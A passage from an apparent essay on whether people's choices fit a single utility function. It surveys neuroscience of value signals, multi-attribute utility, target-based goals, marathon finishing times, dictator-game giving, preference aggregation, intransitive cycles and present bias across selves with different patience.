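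Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed McClure's interpretation in 2007. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued a delayed sum, and found that activity in the supposedly impatient areas tracked this value even when the money was months away. An area that tracks value will respond more strongly to immediate money because people value it more, so McClure's result does not require a separate impatient system.

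In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied two goals that often conflict, taste and health. Dieters rated foods on both, then had their brains scanned while they chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in dieters who showed self-control, but only taste in those who did not. An area at the side of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people resisted tasty but unhealthy food, and appeared to adjust the value signal in the ventromedial area. This looks more like one score in which health has a larger or smaller weight than like two goals that each control some of the choices.

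However, a common scale does not guarantee consistent choices. A dieter who gives health a large weight on Monday and none on Tuesday could use the same scale on both days and still contradict herself. Consistent choices also do not require a common scale in the brain, although *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes one as necessary. Helen, the car buyer who looks at acceleration only to break ties on fuel efficiency, ranks every car consistently without converting one feature into the other.

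### Doubts about value signals

The brain may not have a common currency. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that the brain does not normally compute values in order to choose. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, overlaps with the region that Levy and Glimcher identified.

One problem is that many other things change with value. A larger reward also attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous action, so a neuron that responds to it might be signalling value, attention or vigour. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) raises the same concern about brain-scanning studies that offer only rewards. Punishments help to separate value from attention, because a large loss is bad but still attracts attention.

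Another problem is that the signals often depend on the alternatives. In an experiment published by Wolfram Schultz and Léon Tremblay in 1999, neurons in monkeys responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better and strongly when it was worse. This looks like a record of which option the monkey prefers, whereas a currency should give the reward the same value in both cases. The neurons might only be adjusting their limited range of firing rates to the options available, but Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to conclude that the comparison has already happened.

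Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Amounts of a currency add up, so if one picture signals to a monkey that it will get 0.1 ml of juice, two such pictures shown together for the first time should produce the same response as a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose that four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can start with no preference and become more likely to repeat whatever turns out better than expected. It may end up always taking the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These tendencies produce the best result, but they don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

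A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn like this. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought losses less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to pick the option that could bring losses, which they had got used to picking, even though the other could only have helped them.

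In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that a learner of this kind still needs a common currency while it is learning. To know whether to repeat an action, it has to add up all the rewards that followed, including different kinds such as food and safety. Sripada also argues that when brain systems would lead to different actions, people choose between the systems according to how useful each is likely to be. In experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people relied more on careful planning when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning produced better results. Simple shortcuts fit the same account, because people seem to learn which shortcut works best for each kind of problem.

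The reply makes value important in more places, but Sripada accepts that people who use a shortcut or a learned habit do not compare their options on a common scale at the moment of choice. Palminteri's participants could have learned from a single tally of gains and losses and still have chosen badly when the pairs changed. In judging whether a person's choices fit one utility function, it matters less whether the brain contains a common scale than whether the person trades one goal against another at the same rate from one choice to the next. The evidence in Sripada's review does not settle whether people do.

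### Rational in what sense?

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "rational". Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, uses a distinction that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik drew in 2006. Philosophers and psychologists mostly call people rational if they reach their beliefs and decisions by good reasoning. Economists call people rational if their choices are consistent with one another, as they are when someone maximises expected utility. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness, roughly an animal's expected contribution to later generations.

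A person or animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. The ant that turns back after overshooting its nest does well by the biological standard whether or not it reasons. A person might think hard about every purchase and still fail a test of consistency.

Soklakov defends mental shortcuts on the grounds that they save energy. That is a reason to call them rational in the biological sense. But his equations use a different standard, which requires consistent choices, and a habit that helps people survive doesn't necessarily lead to consistent choices.

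In 2014, the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that natural selection can even favour choices that look intransitive. The animal in their model maximises its rate of food gain. Its current options carry information about the near future, because an option may soon disappear or a better one return.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. An animal sometimes finds two special food items but has time to eat only one. A large item gives 12 units of energy and takes 6 minutes to eat, a medium item gives 8 units and takes 3 minutes, and a small item gives 3 units and takes 1 minute. The animal then goes back to gathering ordinary food, usually at 1 unit a minute. It gathers 2 units a minute when food is plentiful, which is the only time the small item grows. The table gives the animal's total energy gain after ten minutes.

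| Items on offer | Ordinary food per minute | Total after ten minutes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large or medium | 1 | Large 16, medium 15 | Large |
| Medium or small | 2 | Medium 22, small 21 | Medium |
| Small or large | 2 | Small 21, large 20 | Small |

The animal has one goal, food, and pursues it perfectly, yet it takes a large food item over a medium one, a medium one over a small one, and a small one over a large one. An observer who recorded only these choices would conclude that it violates transitivity. The large item is a good choice when there is little else to eat and a poor one when eating it uses up time the animal could spend gathering other food. If we describe each outcome as the total food gained, the cycle disappears.

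The example supports Soklakov's complaint that researchers are too quick to diagnose irrationality. It also removes a reason for believing in multiple goals, since a creature with a single goal can make the same inconsistent choices. To show that a creature has several goals, we need evidence about the goals themselves.

### A separate learner for each need

If evolution did give animals separate systems for separate needs, there should be some advantage in it. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such an advantage in a computer simulation. Their artificial learners moved around a simple world and had to keep several internal levels, comparable to hunger and thirst, close to a target. One kind of learner used a single network, trained on one overall measure of how well it was meeting all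 its needs. The other kind had a separate module for each need, and each module learned only from what happened to that need.

The modular learners coped better when the world changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored more without being told to, because a module with an unmet need would push the learner away from places that suited the other modules, so the learner kept discovering new parts of its world. A single network also has to learn how good each action is for all the needs together, which is harder than learning about one need at a time.

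These results give a plausible reason for a brain to keep its goals separate while it learns, but they do not show that it should keep them separate when it acts. In the simulation, each module scored every possible action, and the learner took the action with the highest total score. Sripada describes the reverse arrangement for habits, in which different rewards share a scale during learning but the options need not share one at the moment of choice. Adding the scores also requires an exchange rate between hunger and thirst, which the designers set when they chose the size of each module's rewards.

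## Weighing several goals in one utility function

Unlike the learners in Dulberg's simulation, people have to find their own exchange rates between goals. If those rates are stable, multi-attribute utility theory shows how to combine any number of goals in one utility function. The standard textbook on the theory is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

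Early users applied the method to public decisions in which goals conflicted. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) describes a study of where to put nuclear power stations on the New England coast. The study used separate utility functions for environmentalists, electricity companies, regulators and local groups. Each function covered the cost, the number of people living within 15 miles, the temperature of the released cooling water and the station's capacity.

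### From separate goals to one formula

In principle, we could measure the job seeker's utility for every possible job by comparing each job with gambles, as we did for job B. With three goals and ten levels of each, this would take about a thousand comparisons. As a shortcut, Keeney and Raiffa suggest checking whether her goals are independent enough to measure her utility for each one separately.

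The main condition is utility independence. Suppose the job seeker thinks a guaranteed salary of £35,000 is as good as a coin toss between £20,000 and £60,000. If she would give the same answer however much free time the job left her, pay is utility independent of free time. This can be true even if free time is not utility independent of pay. With three or more goals, the method also needs preferential independence. For example, the amount of pay she would give up for an extra free day must not depend on how interesting the job is.

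These conditions are different from the independence axiom, despite the similar names. Someone whose attitude to salary gambles depends on her free time can still maximise expected utility, but her utility function has a more complicated formula.

If two goals are utility independent of each other, the person's utility takes this form, as Panchal sets out in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

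Here u₁ and u₂ are her separate utilities for each goal, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The weight k₁ is the utility of getting the best level of the first goal and the worst of the second, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, find these weights with the same kind of comparison. For k₁, she compares top pay and no free time with a gamble that gives her either the best of both goals or the worst of both. The weight k₁ is the chance of getting the best of both at which she is indifferent between the two options.

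### The coin-flip test

The last term in the formula disappears when k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, which leaves a weighted sum. A person's preference between two coin flips shows whether a weighted sum is right for her. The first flip gives her both goals in full on heads and neither on tails. The second gives her only the first goal on heads and only the second on tails. Both flips give her an even chance of achieving each goal, so a person whose utility is a weighted sum must be indifferent between them.

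The first flip is always worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second is worth half of k₁ + k₂.

| k₁ and k₂ | Both goals or neither | Only the first or only the second | Better flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 0.5 | 0.3 | Both or neither |
| 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 0.7 each | 0.5 | 0.7 | One or the other |

With weights of 0.3, the goals are complements: each is worth more when the person also has the other. Pay and free time might be complements for someone who wants to travel. With weights of 0.7, they are substitutes, as two sources of income might be for someone who mainly wants to avoid having no income.

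The difference also affects choices that involve no risk. Suppose one job has a utility of 0.5 on both goals, and another has 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. If both goals have a weight of 0.3, the balanced job has a slightly higher overall utility, at 0.40 against 0.37. If both weights are 0.7, the lopsided job is better, at 0.73 against 0.60.

A version of the test applies to income at different times. Economists usually value a stream of income by adding up the utility from each date. On that view, a coin flip between two good years and two bad years is as good as a flip that gives one good year and one bad year in either order. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that people on average preferred gambles in which good and bad outcomes offset each other. This counts against adding up utility across dates, but it is to be expected if income at one date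 partly substitutes for income at another.

### The three jobs again

Suppose the job seeker is indifferent between the coin flips for all three of her goals, so a weighted sum can represent her preferences. Suppose also that her scores out of 10 are proportional to her utilities for each goal, and that her weights are 0.5 for pay, 0.3 for free time and 0.2 for interest.

| | Pay × 0.5 | Free time × 0.3 | Interest × 0.2 | Total |
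|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Job B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Job C | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

She takes job A. By the same totals, an even chance of A or C is worth 5.8, so she would rather have B for certain. Another person with the same three goals might give free time a weight of 0.5 and pay a weight of 0.3. That person would choose B, which scores 7.2, and rank A last, at 5.2.

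Each weight measures the value to her of moving from the worst outcome to the best on that goal's scale, not how much she cares about the goal in general. If every job paid between £30,000 and £31,000 and she rescaled her scores to that range, pay would get a small weight even if she loved money.

Keeney and Raiffa's method does not show that people satisfy the axioms without help. Keeney recommends a formal model because people find it hard to weigh so much information consistently in their heads. The interview may also create a ranking that the person did not have before. Some people may refuse to trade certain goals for others at any exchange rate, and weights cannot remove this difficulty.

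### Goals as targets

Some goals are to reach a certain level, such as the pass mark in an exam. *Decision making with multiattribute performance targets* (2007) calls people target oriented if their utility depends on whether they meet a target, rather than on how well they do in absolute terms. Being target oriented can be equivalent to maximising utility.

*A target-oriented approach* (2015) gives the example of a woman who knows where she wants to retire but not what living there will cost, so she tries to maximise her chance of having enough. In an illustration with invented numbers, she thinks she will need £200,000 with probability 0.5, £300,000 with probability 0.3 and £400,000 with probability 0.2. Savings of £200,000 would then be enough with probability 0.5, £300,000 with probability 0.8, and £400,000 for certain. These probabilities work as utilities. A certain £300,000 gives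 her a 0.8 chance of success, while a coin flip between £200,000 and £400,000 gives her 0.75, so she avoids the gamble.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi proved in *Expected Utility without Utility* (1995) that this works in general. If we set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, utility rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, and so does the probability that an outcome meets an uncertain target. We can therefore treat any such utility function as a set of beliefs about a target, and expected utility as the chance of meeting it. The woman is risk averse because she thinks a low target is more likely than a high one, so the first £200,000 improves her chances the most.

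The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the gamble. If living costs tend to rise when the stock market does, shares will pay most when she needs the most money, and her chance of reaching the target will depend on more than how likely each level of savings is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the target but admit that none completely convinces them. Since the two descriptions predict the same choices, those choices can't show whether a person has a target in mind.

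Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, extended the approach to several targets and found that it gives the same preferences as conventional multi-attribute utility. The two-goal case shows why. Let u₁ and u₂ now be the chances of meeting two targets, and suppose these chances are independent. Meeting both targets is worth 1, meeting neither is worth 0, and meeting only one is worth k₁ or k₂. The expected utility is then:

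u₁u₂ + k₁u₁(1 − u₂) + k₂u₂(1 − u₁)

Multiplying this out gives the earlier formula. Bordley and Kirkwood compare some of the cases to the ways machines fail. Someone who needs both a visa and a job offer to move abroad is like a machine that stops if either part breaks, so both weights are 0. If her chances are 0.8 and 0.5, her expected utility is 0.4. Someone who needs only one of two job offers is like a machine with a backup, so both weights are 1. With the same chances, her expected utility is 0.9.

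### Round numbers in the marathon

When a person cares only about reaching a certain sum of money, her utility function is a step. Suppose a tenant has £500 and needs £1,000 for the rent on Friday. She maximises her expected utility by staking all her money on a 40 per cent chance of doubling it, even though she would lose £100 on average. The smooth, flattening curve that economists usually draw does not describe her preferences, and we cannot calculate her relative risk aversion at the step because her utility function has no defined slope there.

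Most people with a fixed target also care by how much they beat or miss it. Their utility might jump at the target, or it might only have a kink, with each step towards the target worth more than each step beyond it. Suppose a marathon runner gains 2 units of utility from each minute she cuts from her time until she reaches four hours, and 1 unit from each minute after that. Each minute takes more effort to cut than the last. If the effort of cutting another minute would lose her 1.5 units when she reaches four hours, she does best to finish in four hours. The same is true of every runner with these values who would lose between 1 and 2 units at that point, so runners of different abilities should finish in the same time.

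Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, looked for this pattern in 9,524,071 marathon finishing times. There were 51.4 per cent more finishers in the minute before three hours than in the minute after. The difference was 21.7 per cent at three and a half hours and 29.6 per cent at four hours. The published version (2017) used 9,789,093 times and reached the same conclusion.

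Over the last 2.195 kilometres, runners on course to finish just under a round-number time were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon and official pacesetters did not explain the pattern. If people paid most attention to the first digits of a time, 3:20 should matter as much as 3:30, but it mattered much less. Allen and colleagues accept that some runners may want to impress other people rather than themselves.

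A utility function with a jump or a kink can represent how these runners weigh effort against achievement. Targets that change are harder to represent. Allen and colleagues report that runners who realise they will miss their original target may adopt a slower one during the race. A single utility function with a kink at every round number would produce similar finishing times, so we may not be able to tell from the times alone whether a runner's goals have changed. The likely targets in a marathon are at least easy to identify, unlike the daily income targets that some economists attribute to taxi drivers.

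### Giving money away at different prices

Experiments on generosity test more directly whether people combine two goals consistently. In the usual experiment, the dictator game, one participant decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the cost of giving, so that each decision was like spending a budget on two goods: money for oneself and money for the other person.

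The 176 participants were economics students, who divided 40 to 100 tokens in each decision. A token was worth one to four points, often depending on who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. Most participants made eight decisions, and 34 made eleven. The researchers then chose one decision at random and paid it out.

In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth three points to the dictator or one to the other person. In another, the values were reversed. The table shows what three kinds of dictator would do, with the dictator's points first.

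| Dictator's aim | Tokens worth 3 if kept, 1 if passed | Tokens worth 1 if kept, 3 if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Most money for herself | Keep 40 (120 and 0) | Keep 40 (40 and 0) |
| Equal payments | Keep 10 (30 and 30) | Keep 30 (30 and 30) |
| Largest total | Keep 40 (120 and 0) | Keep none (0 and 120) |

All three dictators are consistent. The first's utility is her own payment, the second's is the smaller of the two payments, and the third's is their sum.

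Andreoni and Miller found that 158 of the 176 participants made no inconsistent choices. Another 14 would have passed with a tiny change to their choices. Only three scored below 0.95 on the CCEI, the consistency index, which is why the researchers report that over 98 per cent of people were consistent with maximising a utility function. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated people who chose at random violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent did with eleven.

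Forty participants kept everything, 25 always equalised the payments, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. Together they made up 43 per cent of the sample. The researchers assigned each of the others to the closest of these three patterns, which brought the totals to 47 per cent selfish, 30 per cent egalitarian and 22 per cent concerned with the total payment. For those who fitted only roughly, they estimated a more flexible utility function. A 1 per cent change in the relative cost of giving changed the ratio between the two payments by about 0.7 per cent in the roughly egalitarian group and 2.6 per cent in the roughly selfish one.

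The estimated preferences also gave sensible predictions for some other experiments. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate, people had cooperated 20 per cent of the time. The estimates implied between 6 and 22 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes zero, the rate expected of purely selfish players. Eckel (2021), in a review also called *Giving according to GARP*, credits the study with establishing that people respond to the cost of giving much as they respond to prices when they shop.

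Some participants also seemed to dislike being worse off than others. The researchers gave the 34 people in the last session fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A participant with 10 tokens for herself and 130 for the other person could choose payments of $1 and $13, or reduce them to $0.60 and $7.80 by valuing tokens at 6 cents. People chose the full 10 cents in 88 per cent of decisions. Eight people sometimes chose less, mostly when the other person was getting more than they were. A utility function that includes envy could account for four of the eight, but the other four made choices that no well-behaved function of the two payments could fit.

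The main experiment supports the idea that people can weigh their own interests and other people's on one scale. Like other tests of GARP, it did not check the independence axiom. Participants also made all their choices in a single session, so the results don't show whether their weights would be the same a month later.

### When dictators can take

Andreoni and Miller's participants could give money but not take it. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, also let dictators take money from the other player in some versions of the game. Each player had $5, and the dictator received another $5, which she could share. In the last version, both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

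| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% |

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take money could reverse people's generosity. These results are a problem for any theory in which dictators care only about the final payments. A dictator who ranks the payments consistently might take a dollar once she can, but she should not switch from giving a dollar to giving nothing, because she could have given nothing before.

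It is less clear that individuals switch in this way. Each of List's dictators played only one version, so he compared different people. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, repeated the comparison with 71 dictators and found that the share who gave fell from 64 to 42 per cent when they could also take. At least half of those who could take did so, and, unlike in earlier studies, not many left the payments as they were. A fixed ranking could produce this result, but only if some people preferred both giving and taking to doing nothing. The utility functions in Andreoni and Miller's main test rule out that pattern, as do the standard models of fairness.

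List's explanation is that the available options affect which social norm people apply. Keeping all her own money is the most selfish thing a dictator can do when she can only give, but it looks moderate when she can also take. The version with earned money fits this explanation, because two thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took. We could restore consistency by describing the outcomes more fully, as we did for the mother who wanted to toss a coin for the treat. Keeping $5 when one could have taken more would then be a different outcome from keeping $5 when one could only give.

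This distinction passes Broome's test, since it is reasonable to care whether one has been as selfish as possible. But it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because utilities measured when people can only give may not hold when they can take. Andreoni and Miller's experiment could not detect this problem, because every budget in it ran from giving nothing to giving everything. They partly expected it, and concluded that theories of fairness may need to include the context as well as the payments.

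Bardsley thinks it more likely that giving is an artefact of the experiment. When a researcher gives participants money and invites them to share it, they may give because they think they are expected to. In that case, the consistency that Andreoni and Miller found would come from people following the same expectation in every decision, and could reveal little about how much they care about strangers.

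Abraham and Krčál tried to make the game more like asking for help by letting the other player decide whether to take part. The option to take then had a smaller effect, reducing the share who gave from 50 to 43 per cent. This could mean that people's concern for others is more stable in realistic situations. But each version had fewer than 40 dictators, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

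## Why consistent goals can add up to inconsistent choices

Most of Andreoni and Miller's dictators made consistent trade-offs between their own money and a stranger's, but a person's goals need not combine this way. Suppose we treat each goal as a separate self whose preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Whether the whole person's preferences satisfy them too depends on how she settles disagreements between these selves. Economists have studied the same problem for groups of people, and several of their theorems also apply to a single person.

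### Harsanyi's theorem inside one person

The best known of these theorems comes from John Harsanyi, who argued in 1955 that a society should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the "members" can also be one person's competing interests. Applied to these interests, or selves, the theorem assumes that each self and the whole person satisfy the axioms, and that she is indifferent between two gambles whenever all her selves are. Her overall utility must then be a weighted sum of her selves' utilities, with the same weights in every choice. If she also prefers a gamble whenever at least one self prefers it and none objects, all the weights are positive.

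Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin flips. We can adapt it to the job seeker by treating her as two selves, one that cares about pay and one that cares about free time, each with utilities from 0 to 1. Her overall utility is 0 for the worst of both, 1 for the best of both, w for top pay with no free time, and v for the reverse. We want to find her overall utility, u, for a job that has a utility of a to the pay self and s to the free-time self.

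The pay self is indifferent between the job's pay with no free time and a gamble, also with no free time, that gives top pay with probability a and the worst pay otherwise. The free-time self gets no free time either way, so it is indifferent too. By unanimity the person is also indifferent, so the job's pay with no free time is worth a × w to her. By the same reasoning, the worst pay with the job's free time is worth s × v.

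Now compare two coin flips. The first gives her the job on heads and the worst of both on tails. The second gives her the job's pay with no free time on heads, and the worst pay with the job's free time on tails. Each self has the same chances in both flips, so both selves are indifferent and so is she. The first flip is worth half of u and the second is worth half of aw + sv, so:

u = aw + sv

This is the same coin-flip test for a weighted sum, but unanimity now requires her to pass it. The person who needs both a visa and a job offer to move abroad fails, because either one is useless to her without the other. She maximises expected utility, and she has good reason to ignore the unanimous indifference of her selves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept unanimity about outcomes that are certain but not about gambles, which seems to me a sensible position when the selves belong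 to one person.

The theorem also rules out fewer preferences than it appears to. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), if the individual preferences are diverse enough, any preferences over the available options that satisfy the axioms can be expressed as a weighted sum. For example, the three jobs' scores on pay, free time and interest differ enough that we can find weights to match any utilities for the jobs, if we allow negative weights. So to test whether someone's weights are stable, we need to see her choose between many more options than she has goals.

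Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a person already satisfies the axioms. The online essay *A fungibility theorem* gives a related result that offers people a reason to satisfy them. Suppose a person chooses a policy for all her future decisions, and no other policy would serve one of her values better on average without serving another worse. Then her policy maximises some weighted sum of those values.

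A painter has eight hours a day to divide between painting and paid work. She can earn £10 an hour on half of her days and £20 on the others. If she always splits the day equally, she averages £60 and four hours of painting a day. If she instead paints all day when the wage is £10 and works all day when it is £20, she averages £80 and the same four hours of painting. The equal split earns less because she gives up £10 for an hour of painting on some days and £20 on others. She would avoid this loss if she valued an hour of painting at £15 every day and worked only when the wage was higher.

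The second policy is better only if she cares about averages. If she wants to paint every day, she may reasonably prefer the equal split. Readers of the essay also objected that the right weights depend on the options a person expects to have. Someone who works out a new compromise between her values for each choice can choose efficiently every time and still use different weights from one choice to the next.

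### When the selves vote

A person who doesn't know how much each goal matters might just count how many goals favour each option. For the job seeker, this produces a cycle: job A beats B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and free time, and C beats A on free time and interest. Majority voting in elections can produce the same kind of cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. The cycle arises because majority rule ignores the size of each difference. Each job's scores add up to 18, so if she weighted the goals equally, she would be indifferent between all three.

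May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that people with several criteria often have circular preferences of this kind. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes the experiment behind the argument, in which May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
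|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as majority rule predicts. Nobody chose the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, and 21 of them put the most intelligent first and the least intelligent last. May concluded that utility theory could not even approximately represent people's preferences in many economic situations. This seems too strong, since most of the students chose consistently and none was choosing a real partner.

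Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that majority rule did not appeal much to May's students, but think it becomes more tempting as the number of qualities grows. If one option is better than another on eleven of twelve equally important qualities, and we know only the rankings, the choice seems obvious. Yet with twelve options, even a rule of preferring the option that is better on eleven qualities can lead to a cycle.

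Cycles can also arise when one goal matters much more than another. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two candidates' scores differ by less than three points, she treats them as equal and picks the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 116, 118 and 120, and 7, 3 and 0 years of experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but the third to the first because of IQ. In 1969, Tversky selected people who seemed to use a rule like this and found the predicted cycles in their choices.

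Missing information has a similar effect. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found in 1974 that people give more weight to a quality when they know it for both options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone awarding a scholarship on the basis of these grades:

| | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student X | A | B | – |
| Student Y | B | – | A |
| Student Z | – | A | B |

If she relies mainly on the subject that two students share, she prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history, and Z to X on maths.

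### How common are real cycles?

Veit considers the evidence against transitive preferences substantial. In 2011, the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed much of it. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with people having transitive preferences that varied from one occasion to the next.

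In many of these studies, researchers offer the same pair of options repeatedly and record which one a person chooses more often. Suppose the job seeker ranks the jobs by pay, by free time and by interest, each a third of the time. Her ranking is transitive on every occasion. Over many trials, though, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A researcher who looked only at her most frequent choices would find a cycle.

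Regenwetter and colleagues used a stricter test. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if all of a person's choices come from transitive rankings, the proportions of trials on which she makes these three choices cannot add up to more than 2. The job seeker's proportions add up to exactly 2. If she made each choice 90 per cent of the time, they would add up to 2.7, and switching between transitive rankings could not explain her behaviour.

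May's result is open to the same doubt. If every student had judged each pair by a single quality picked at random, about 30 per cent would have chosen the cycle that May observed and about 4 per cent the opposite one. In fact, 17 of his 62 students (27 per cent) chose the first cycle and none chose the opposite, which is not far from those figures for such a small sample. Some of the 17 may have chosen whichever option was better on more qualities, as May thought, but others may have judged by a different quality each time.

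Other cycles are harder to dismiss as changes of mind. In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported predictable cycles in choices between gambles that work like rock-paper-scissors. Each gamble will probably pay more than the next, and the last will probably pay more than the first. Researchers usually have to design the options carefully to produce cycles, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often cycles occur in everyday life. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people who notice a cycle in their choices tend to correct it.

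### Selves with different patience

Economists often assume that each period of waiting reduces a reward's value to a person by the same proportion. The share of the value that remains after one period is her discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next period is worth 9 to her now. Under this assumption, if she prefers one future reward to another, the passage of time alone will not change her mind.

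Jackson and Yariv showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that choices are no longer stable over time when selves with different discount factors decide together, for example when a person gives equal weight to a patient self with a factor of 0.9 and an impatient self with a factor of 0.5.

| Reward | Value to patient self | Value to impatient self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
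| 13 one period later | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 10 | 3.49 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 13 in period 11 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 2.04 |

The patient self would always wait for the 13, and the impatient self would always take the 10. The person who combines them takes 10 now over 13 in the next period, but plans to wait for the 13 when both rewards are ten periods further away. Ten periods later, she faces the first choice again and takes the 10. The impatient self cares so little about distant rewards that the patient self effectively decides between them, but both selves care about immediate rewards, so both influence the choice when it arrives.

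Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv proved that it occurs whenever a person maximises a fixed weighted sum of the utilities of several selves who enjoy rewards equally but differ in patience. If the selves' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value of a reward t periods away is proportional to 1/(1 + t). Economists and psychologists already used this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe impatience.

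Combining the selves in another way would not solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem applies to any smooth utility function that respects unanimity and ranks streams of rewards the same way regardless of when they begin. If the selves differ in patience, such a function must reflect the preferences of only one self. Letting the selves vote does not help either, because it produces cycles unless the possible streams of rewards are very limited.

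Pitis uses the same idea to explain procrastination. A person can work or play each day. A day of play gives her 0.5 units of value and her playful self has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives her 0.3 units and her working self has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two selves' values gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
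| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she will face the same choice with the same values, so she will put off work for another day. If she never anticipates this, she plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Jackson and Yariv suggest that such inner conflicts may explain why people are inconsistent about saving and exercise. They also note that the evidence is mixed, since many people are consistent over time when researchers give them simple choices. Present bias does not show that a person has several selves, because a single self who discounts hyperbolically would make the same choices. McClure's brain scans also fail to show this, since a single value signal could explain them equally well.

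Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the theorem assumes more than consistency over time. A person is consistent if she sticks to her plans, but Jackson and Yariv also require her to compare future rewards in the same way at every date. Without this second requirement, she can give weight to both selves and still carry out her plans, as long as each self's weight is multiplied by its discount factor every period. If the selves in the example start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights by period 10 is 0.9¹⁰ to 0.5¹⁰, which gives the patient self 99.7 per cent of the total. She still prefers to wait for the 13, as she planned.

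These shifting weights are equivalent to judging each self's satisfaction over a lifetime, always measured from the same starting date. To show why this can be fair, Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada quickly spends much of hers, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

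I find the argument less convincing for the selves of one person. Ada's spending uses up her claim to the inheritance, but relaxing today does not obviously use up a person's claim to relax in ten years. It is also unclear what one person's starting date would be, whereas the twins' is the day they inherited the money.

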